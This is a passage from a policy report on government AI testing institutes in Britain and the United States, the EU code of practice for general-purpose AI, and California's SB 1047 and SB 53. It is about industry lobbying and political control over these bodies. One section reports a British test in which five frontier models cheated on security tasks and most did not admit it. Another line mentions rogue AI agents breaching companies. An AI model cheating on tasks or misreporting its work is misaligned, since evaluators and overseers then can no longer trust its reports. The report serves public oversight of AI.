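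| Publication in 2026 | Results on five models in July | Stopped publishing its research |

### How a model reaches the testers

In May 2026 the American centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. These agreements let the centre evaluate models before public release, test them again afterwards and do research with the companies. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators can't tell whether a model is able to help with an attack if it refuses to try. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

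CAISI described any fixes that follow from its tests as "voluntary product improvements". It announced no pass mark, no minimum time with a model and no rule on who may publish the results. The announced terms would not stop a company from releasing a model after a bad result, or require anyone to tell the public about that result.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required American developers to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government, but Donald Trump repealed it within hours of taking office (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025).

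Access in Britain is voluntary too. Microsoft announced a British agreement alongside its American one, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, but provided Gemini 3 beforehand. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had also provided their latest models before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There may be good commercial reasons for that policy, but it also means that a company can refuse access without the public finding out.

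Ministers have considered ending the institute's reliance on companies' consent. When an MP asked in June 2025 whether pre-release testing would become mandatory, the minister Feryal Clark promised AI legislation and pointed to the institute's research (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Fourteen months later, the institute still needed the companies' consent.

### A British test of five models

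*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that a British institute gave five frontier models computer security tasks to see whether they cheated. All five did, and most did not admit it when asked.

To run such a test, the institute needs a record of the model's steps as well as its answers. Suppose an exercise asks a model to break into a practice system and retrieve a password, and the model finds the password in a file that the testers left behind by mistake. A tester who checked only the answer would see the correct password and count it as a success. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, made a similar point to the Associated Press: an agent's flight booking may look right even though the agent made a huge mistake on the way, and only a record of every step would reveal it. If a company supplied a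 model but withheld that record, cheating would be much harder to detect.

The result reflected badly on every developer involved, which is some evidence that dependence on access had not made the institute timid. But because no developer was singled out, none had a special reason to retaliate. A damaging report on one company's model in the week of its planned launch would be a harder test of the institute's independence. The institute also had no power to make developers fix or withdraw a model.

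### What each side gains

Company access gives governments knowledge that they could not get elsewhere. Their staff can see what a model does before criminals or foreign states can use it, and can compare models from rival companies that would never show them to each other. De Zoete, the British institute's director, attributed this to "trusted relationships" with developers in a letter to a parliamentary committee. But an official who needs a company's trust has a reason to avoid a public argument with it.

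A company that works with government testers gains a check that outsiders find more credible than its own and that it can cite against critics, as Google did over Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also learns early which abilities worry officials and can influence how they measure them. The American centre develops best practices with industry and is the companies' main point of contact in the federal government. If a legislature later needs a testing standard, it may well adopt one that the companies helped to design.

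By August 2026 OpenAI was asking American policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may sincerely want competent testers, or prefer a voluntary partner to a regulator that can impose fines, or both. Either way, the request makes it hard to believe that the largest companies want no government testing at all.

People also move between the two sides. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, joined Britain's AI taskforce and later became head of AI safety at the American institute. In 2026 Matt Clifford, who helped organise the Bletchley summit, resigned as chair of ARIA, a British government research agency. In response, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, asked ministers whether they would review the rules on moves between senior policy posts and major technology companies. He also asked them to publish the advice they had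 received and any measures to limit conflicts of interest.

### The missing model of September 2026

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, without giving the British institute access beforehand. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, while similar American organisations did get access. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". In his letter to the committee, De Zoete acknowledged the missed evaluation and said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

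Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British institute until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the official American reason was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

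That concern is reasonable, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software is useful for attack as well as defence, and a government may want to repair its own systems before more people have the model. The American official also said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The British test of Astra is consistent with that statement only if American testers had finished testing it first, which neither government has confirmed.

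The White House's request was not binding, but the companies had good reason to comply because earlier in 2026 the same administration had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position, so that American developers could again share models with Britain before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) took this as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that the reversal followed lobbying by Narayan, by then Britain's AI minister. Britain regained its access through diplomacy and could lose it again in a future disagreement. A British law requiring companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain would have been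 of limited help, because Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers.

The dispute also exposed a weakness in the international network of institutes. Governments agreed to create the network at the Seoul summit in 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members included Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. Members compare methods and run joint tests, which helps countries that can't afford a large institute. But the network has no models to share, so each member depends on developers for access, and most of those developers are American. In September 2026, one founding member asked those developers to withhold their models from another founding member.

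### New names and new instructions

Both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Britain did so in February, when it said the AI Security Institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech.

The United States followed in June, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The renamed centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for malign influence in foreign AI systems. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, its main role stayed more or less the same, since it kept the voluntary agreements and the evaluations. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety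 Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* cites a Wired report from before the renaming that staff had been told to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in the models they evaluated.

The most awkward new instruction was to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. If the centre found a serious danger in an American model, a foreign regulator could cite the finding to justify a new rule. The centre's duty to find dangers therefore conflicts with its duty to oppose foreign regulation, whoever runs the centre.

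The new remits also suited companies that wanted fewer rules, and they included little about discrimination and the other present harms that critics of the Bletchley summit had raised. But politicians announced the changes as their own policy, and there is no public evidence that any company asked for them.

### The June 2026 order on testing before release

The American government moved part of the testing work towards its security agencies in 2026. Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but withdrew it because he thought it might "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed a similar version on 2 June.

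The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up this procedure:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's hacking abilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, makes the decision after consulting other officials.
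3. If the model does reach it, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. By its own terms, the order also cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or approval before release, which is close to what Sam Altman asked the Senate for in 2023. The order covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside this procedure unless it was also good at hacking.

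The order gave the commerce department's testing centre a small formal role. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is one of several that the lead agencies must consult. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the new process might build on the centre's existing evaluations, because much of the government's technical expertise was there.

The order told officials to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers" and did not mention civil society. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the White House had completed the framework by early August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies. The White House had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the tests secret makes sense,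 since a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn from them, but it is harder to justify secrecy about the terms on which companies take part. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

### Who directs the American centre

The commerce department hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes an order of 29 September that directed the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super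 intelligence". The centre got its latest name after that order.

In October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Cairncross's office reportedly asked companies to withhold models from Britain.

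On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to answer informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared politicians might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

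The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks from his science and technology advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership. An official had given The Information a more direct explanation in October, saying that problems coordinating with the commerce department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. That is plausible, given how many agencies the June order involves. But coordination does not require the centre to stop publishing, and it had stopped well before the reported move.

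### Industry capture and political control

A testing institute can lose its independence to the companies it tests or to the politicians it works for. A company might withhold models, offer jobs to evaluators or press for easy tests. A politician might dismiss the director, redirect the research or keep a result secret. In both cases the public would see much the same thing, an institute that finds little wrong or publishes nothing, and could not identify the cause from that alone.

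In the American case, the evidence for political control is much stronger than the evidence for company influence. Officials dismissed a director, rewrote the centre's remit and arranged for its staff to answer to the White House, while the best-known company in the industry asked for the centre to have more support. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. Political and company interests can also align, if a government that wants quick releases suppresses a result that a company would dislike. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter of national security encourages secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

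The two problems need different remedies, and one of the obvious ones could make political control worse.

| Safeguard | Effect on dependence on companies | Effect on political control |
|---|---|---|
| A legal right to test models before release | Companies can no longer withhold a model | Politicians could use the tests to delay a company they dislike |
| A waiting period before evaluators join a company they have tested | Evaluators have less reason to please a future employer | Little |
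| A fixed term for the director, with dismissal only for stated causes | Little | Politicians can't easily replace a director who reports bad news |
| A legal duty to publish results by a set date | Companies can't bargain over publication | Politicians can't quietly suppress a result |

A duty to publish is the only safeguard in the table that works against both. It would need an exception for details that help attackers. Someone outside the institute and the executive would have to check how often officials used the exception, because otherwise they could classify any embarrassing result. Private evaluators can fill some of the gap, but a company can limit their access or end the arrangement.

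A legislature could do that checking if the institute answers to it. Britain's Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July 2026 to meet the AI Security Institute for an inquiry into AI and the future of work. On 7 September, the committee complained that it had waited almost two months for a reply and that the date offered fell during the party conference recess, when its members would be away.

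## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act of 2024, whereas Britain and the United States can test a new model only if its developer agrees. The act obliges companies to document their general-purpose models and to assess and reduce the serious risks of the most capable ones. General-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can serve many different uses. The act states companies' duties broadly, so the EU commissioned a code of practice that explains in detail how to fulfil them. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) describes the code as key to putting the act into effect. Companies, governments and civil society groups first fought over whether the act should cover general-purpose models, and then over the wording of the code.

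### The fight over the AI Act in late 2023

The European Parliament's text of June 2023 put "foundation models", large models on which other products run, in a separate category. It would have required their developers to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Parliament then negotiated in private with the member governments and the European Commission.

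Companies sent governments their own proposed wording. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that opposes corporate lobbying, obtained some of these papers through freedom of information requests for its investigation *Byte by byte* (2023). Meta's 134-page paper copied the negotiators' working document, which set out each institution's position in columns, but replaced the column for the final agreement with "Meta's suggestion". Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts. It also commented on a plan for a stricter tier of rules four days before the press reported the plan, which suggests that someone in the talks had told the company.

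In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy rejected legal duties for foundation models. In a joint paper, they asked instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). The codes would carry no sanctions at first (Euractiv, *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models*, 2023). Strict rules could apply to ChatGPT, for example, but not to GPT-4, the model that powered it (Meyer, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, 2023).

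Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, defended this position in a statement that Willison (2023) quotes. Mensch argued that people can write malware in the programming language C, but the law bans malware rather than C. One weakness of this comparison is that a programming language does nothing until someone writes a program in it, while a large model may already be able to explain how to make a toxin. Businesses that build products on a model also can't inspect its training, so a rule that applies only to them makes them responsible for problems they can't fix. Axel Voss, a conservative German member of Parliament, replied that even self-regulation would need minimum standards for transparency and cybersecurity, which Parliament was asking for.

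The two sides reached a compromise in December. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), every general-purpose model has to meet basic transparency and copyright rules, and stricter rules apply by default to models that took more than 10^25 calculation steps to train. Engineers often estimate the number of steps by multiplying the model's parameters by the units of text in its training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion units of text would need about 9 × 10^24 steps, just under the threshold, and a model twice that size with the same data would exceed it. At the time of the compromise, perhaps only GPT-4 and one or two other models exceeded the threshold. Some experts told Wei and colleagues in interviews that companies had lobbied to raise the threshold and to widen an exemption for open-source models.

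The act made the duties law, so France, Germany and Italy did not get pure self-regulation. But it omitted most of Parliament's other demands, including the checks on fundamental rights, and left much of the detail to a code that companies would help to write. Verfassungsblog called the basic rules "a tiger too toothless". Mensch told Le Monde that the act was "perfectly manageable".

### Mistral and Cédric O

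Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral, was France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022. He became a shareholder in the company in April 2023 through his consulting firm and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a parliamentary hearing. He had said as a minister that "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in Europe and America, but while advising Mistral he called the rules for foundation models "counterproductive" and helped start an open letter against them from 150 European companies.

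His new financial interest is an obvious explanation for his change of position, but he may also have sincerely changed his mind. ChatGPT came out between the two statements and convinced many French politicians that Europe would soon depend on American models. In the 2026 hearing, O still argued that Europe could defend its values only if it had companies able to compete with American ones, because regulation always comes too late.

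Mistral had remarkable access to senior officials for a company with 22 employees. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department about two months after the company's founding and dined with President Macron. Stanislas Polu of Dust, another start-up at the dinner, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and heard Macron announce a policy based on it the next. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries in six months. It argued for regulating the uses of models rather than the models themselves, and the German government took up this argument.

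A French senator, Catherine Morin-Desailly, told the government that O and Mistral had influenced its position, according to PYMNTS. The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, denied the allegations and pointed to the ethics authority that supervises former ministers, Digital Watch reported in *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*.

This authority's opinion, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), barred O from investing in companies he had supervised or made decisions about in office, and Mistral did not yet exist then. For other digital companies, it only suggested that he consult the authority before investing. Digital Watch and Corporate Europe Observatory both overstate this restriction when they say that the authority had forbidden him to own shares in technology companies. The limits on lobbying were stricter. Until May 2025 he could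 not approach the ministries responsible for the economy, finance or digital affairs, and he also could not approach ministers who had served alongside him. The opinion does not mention the president, so whether O broke these conditions depends on whom he spoke to. Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024) reported that the authority had opened a file on him, which does not establish that he broke them.

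Corporate Europe Observatory says Mistral and Aleph Alpha "captured" the negotiations together with the large American companies. The evidence of influence is much stronger here than at any of the summits, because a former French digital minister, Cédric O, advised Mistral, the companies had meetings at the highest level, and the government's position matched their requests. But France wanted a national AI champion for its own reasons and might have taken the same position without O. Whether the outcome harmed the public is also disputed, since the act still regulates the most capable models.

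Mistral's main argument was that it offered Europe an alternative to American technology. That argument weakened somewhat in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that the two companies were negotiating while Mistral lobbied. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. A simpler explanation is that both companies wanted light rules. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that by March 2025 Mensch considered the regulation "in a workable state" and thought Europe had bigger problems.

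### Meetings and money in Brussels

Corporate Europe Observatory has counted meetings about AI from public registers. In its figures, industry includes trade associations.

| Officials | Period | Meetings on AI | With industry | With civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Commission officials | 2023, published that November | 97 | 84 (87%) | 12 (12%) |
| Senior Commission officials | 2023, published in March 2024 | Not given | 78% | Not given |
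| Members of the European Parliament | 2023, until 12 October | 277 | 185 (67%) | About 10% |
| Members of the European Parliament | 2019 to 2022 | Not given | 56% | 13% |

The two Commission figures for industry's share of meetings in 2023, 87% and 78%, are hard to reconcile. Lowering the share from 87% to 78% would take at least eleven extra meetings late in the year, all with people outside industry, so the second count probably used different definitions. On either count, companies had most of the meetings. Google alone had ten with commissioners and their staff, almost as many as all civil society groups together.

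The technology sector's lobbying budgets in Brussels also rose, from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. Cierra's *The Simplification Trap*, a company blog post, puts them at €151 million in 2025. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million that year, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. These sums cover all digital policy, not just AI. A law that regulates companies will also produce many meetings with them, so the numbers are better evidence of unequal access than of influence on any particular clause.

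### How the experts and participants wrote the code

In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to chair four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The chairs published three drafts for comment, missed a deadline in May 2025 and delivered the final text on 10 July.

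Developers of general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could join only the working groups and large plenary meetings. Participants in these meetings had to submit questions in advance through an app and vote on them, and the organisers normally considered the top ten. They could react with emojis but couldn't unmute themselves or write comments.

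Sources told the investigators that the organisers had promised to share the minutes of the developers' workshops but did not. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and heard that only minor changes were still possible. The European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants but did not get one, so its secretary general wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

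Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers. This was true of the number of participants, but not of time with the chairs. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. There was also a practical reason to hold separate workshops with developers, since only they know whether a proposed test is feasible, but this did not justify withholding the minutes.

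Access became more unequal near the end of the drafting. According to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, leading American companies had bilateral meetings and were the only participants to see the latest version. BeBeez reported that EU officials presented a final draft to model developers in Brussels in early July. Reporters Without Borders had already walked out. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker without them, though one representative worried that their presence let the companies "rubber stamp" the result.

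Campaigners also objected to three organisations that the Commission had hired to support the drafting: the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, and the think tank CEPS. Wavestone had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won an award as a Microsoft partner. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's paying members included all the largest American technology companies. Insiders said the three mostly organised meetings and summarised written comments. That work could still matter, because a busy chair might read only the objections included in a summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties were not illegal or automatically a conflict of interest, but could be a problem for democratic legitimacy.

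The Commission did not answer the investigators before they published. In June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). They said the Commission had still not responded (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). The Commission's announcement of the final code stressed the independence of the thirteen experts and the number of participants. These details about who was consulted do not address the complaint, which was about who had the chairs' attention.

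### What changed between the drafts

Two parts of the code show how its text changed during drafting: the list of "systemic risks", which developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce, and the section on copyright.

| Provision | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the mandatory list | On an optional list | Not a named risk, but companies must consider risks to fundamental rights |
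| Copyright in datasets from others | "Due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information | No separate measure |
| Use of a model to infringe copyright | A prohibition | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output | Technical safeguards, and a prohibition in the terms of use |

In confidential papers to member governments, Google and Microsoft argued in identical words that discrimination should be moved to the optional risks, and the third draft moved it there. A company would have to check for it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the companies coordinated and "got their way". The identical wording is good evidence of coordination, or at least of a shared source such as a trade association.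 But the companies sent the papers to governments, not to the chairs, so the wording does not show that the papers persuaded the chairs.

The chairs could have reached the same result by reading the law narrowly. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so discrimination might not count, because a crude hiring program can discriminate as badly as an advanced one. The Center for Democracy & Technology objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the act itself names harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risk. The objection is strong. An advanced model may be no more biased than a crude program, but if thousands of employers and banks adopt the same model because it is so capable, they all adopt its biases.

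Members of Parliament who had worked on the act also protested. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they warned Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, that such risks could "profoundly disrupt the European economy and democracy" and asked her to reject a code that did not cover them. Fortune (2025) linked their worry to lobbying by American companies and pressure from the Trump administration.

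The final code names four risks that every developer of a highly capable model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also list other possible systemic risks, and must consider risks to fundamental rights when they do so, but each company makes the first judgement about whether such a risk is systemic for its model. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, says the code was "diluted at each stage" until protections for human rights were optional. This describes the third draft better than the final text, whose protections are weaker than the second draft's but stronger than the third's.

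The copyright chapter provoked the hardest lobbying. The trade association BusinessEurope called it the "make or break" chapter. Google and Microsoft argued that the early drafts reversed the burden of proof by making developers show that they had complied. Writers' groups argued that the burden fell on authors, who can't complain about a company's use of their books if they don't know which books it used. The final chapter leaves out datasets from third parties, as companies wanted, but it moved back towards the writers' position on infringing uses of a model.

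A third dispute, over the role of independent experts, dated from the negotiations over the act itself. In 2023, Microsoft asked to delete the references to such experts, while the American government suggested that they need only be "sufficiently" independent. The code nevertheless requires developers of the most capable models to have qualified outsiders evaluate those models, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation only if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if it searches for suitable evaluators and finds none. Both exceptions leave room for abuse, but the code still requires more than companies promised in Seoul, where they agreed only to explain how outsiders took part, "if at all".

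### Companies that thought the code too heavy

Meta called the second draft of the code "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. The US Mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. In July 2025 dozens of European start-ups asked the EU to pause enforcement of the AI Act, and a coalition that included Mistral's founders, Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy opposed the Act's timetable.

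Virkkunen promised in February 2025 that the code would not create "any extra burden". According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the final text is likewise meant to help companies meet their existing duties "without creating new ones".

Because signing was voluntary, the companies could seek concessions in return for signing. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the developers refused to sign, so the drafters wanted to offer them enough to win their support. The Commission also had leverage, because the AI Act lets it impose its own common rules if a code is late or inadequate. It did not use that power, and approved the code with the member governments in August.

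### Who signed

Aleph Alpha, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. The Commission had published the full list of signatories by 11 August 2025, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025). The list included no large Chinese developer. Google signed but warned that the AI Act and the code could slow AI in Europe.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, calling the other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. Its choice is surprising given its poor record of publishing safety reports, but it fits the trade association's view that copyright mattered most.

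A company that doesn't sign the code must still comply with the AI Act. The Commission offers signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty, as Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance by other means and may face closer scrutiny, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) notes that signing creates no presumption that a company complies with the act.

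### Enforcement since August 2026 and the Omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to the timetable in the Commission's announcement of the code, its AI Office gained that power in August 2026 for new models and will gain it in August 2027 for models that were on the market before the duties began.

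The AI Office can demand documents from a developer, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company that ignores a request for information or answers it with false information.

Meanwhile, the EU has delayed other parts of the act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on AI and data protection. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) traces many of the proposals to requests from large technology companies. The Commission also had its own motive, since it had spent a year promising simpler rules in the name of competitiveness.

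The AI part of the EU's Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it postpones the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. Civil society groups had protested when the third draft of the code made measures against such abuse material voluntary. The ban gave them a binding rule on this point, though outside the code.

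In 2023 Mistral, Microsoft and three governments argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI rather than the models. By the end of 2026 the Commission could enforce the rules on new models, but the rules on high-risk uses would not apply for at least another year.

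## State laws in the United States and the industry's political spending

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so the binding rules for American developers have come from the states. California matters most because 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are there, by its governor's count (Newsom, 2024). State senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills to regulate developers of the most capable models. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit, and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. The two bills show how companies that had made promises in Seoul responded when a legislature proposed to enforce something similar.

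### What each bill required

The texts are in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* and GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Companies covered | Every developer of such a model | Every developer for basic duties, those with revenue above $500 million for the rest |
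| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of a "critical harm" is unreasonable | No ban, but large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in danger |
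| New supervisory body | Board of Frontier Models | None |

The computing threshold is ten times the European Union's. Critical harms under SB 1047 included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

The ban on release was similar to the promise that companies had made in Seoul, but the companies would no longer have judged their own compliance. California's attorney general could have sued a developer, and a court would have decided whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

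The penalties also differ. If a violation of SB 1047 caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53's maximum is $1 million for each violation, whatever the model cost.

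SB 53 kept the published safety plans, the incident reports and the protection for employees who report dangers. It also kept a plan for a public computing cluster that researchers and start-ups could use.

### What the companies wrote

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He also argued that the federal government should set rules on AI and national security. Google and Meta had sent critical letters in June, a month after they signed the Seoul commitments. Meta worried most about open models, because the bill would have required developers to take reasonable care over modified copies of their models as well as the originals, but the duty to shut a model down covered only copies that the developer controlled.

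In July 2024, Anthropic asked for the bill to penalise companies for the harm they caused instead of policing their precautions beforehand, and to drop a planned new agency. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener amended the bill in response to the industry's criticism without conceding every point. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described a Division of Frontier Models in an earlier version, and the amended bill replaced it with a nine-member board inside an existing agency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

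OpenAI opposed SB 1047, although Sam Altman had asked the US Senate in 2023 for a federal licensing agency. These positions can be consistent, since a company can want federal rules and oppose state ones. But no such federal bill was close to passing in 2024, so defeating SB 1047 meant having no binding rule. The bill was also milder than Altman's proposal because it did not require a licence.

Of these four companies, only Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote. OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they followed the European code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. Anthropic already published most of what SB 53 requires, so the law required little more of it and put pressure on rivals that published less. This gave Anthropic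 a commercial reason to support the law, but it doesn't mean the support was insincere.

### The veto and the governor's experts

Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. He said this could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used a system in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

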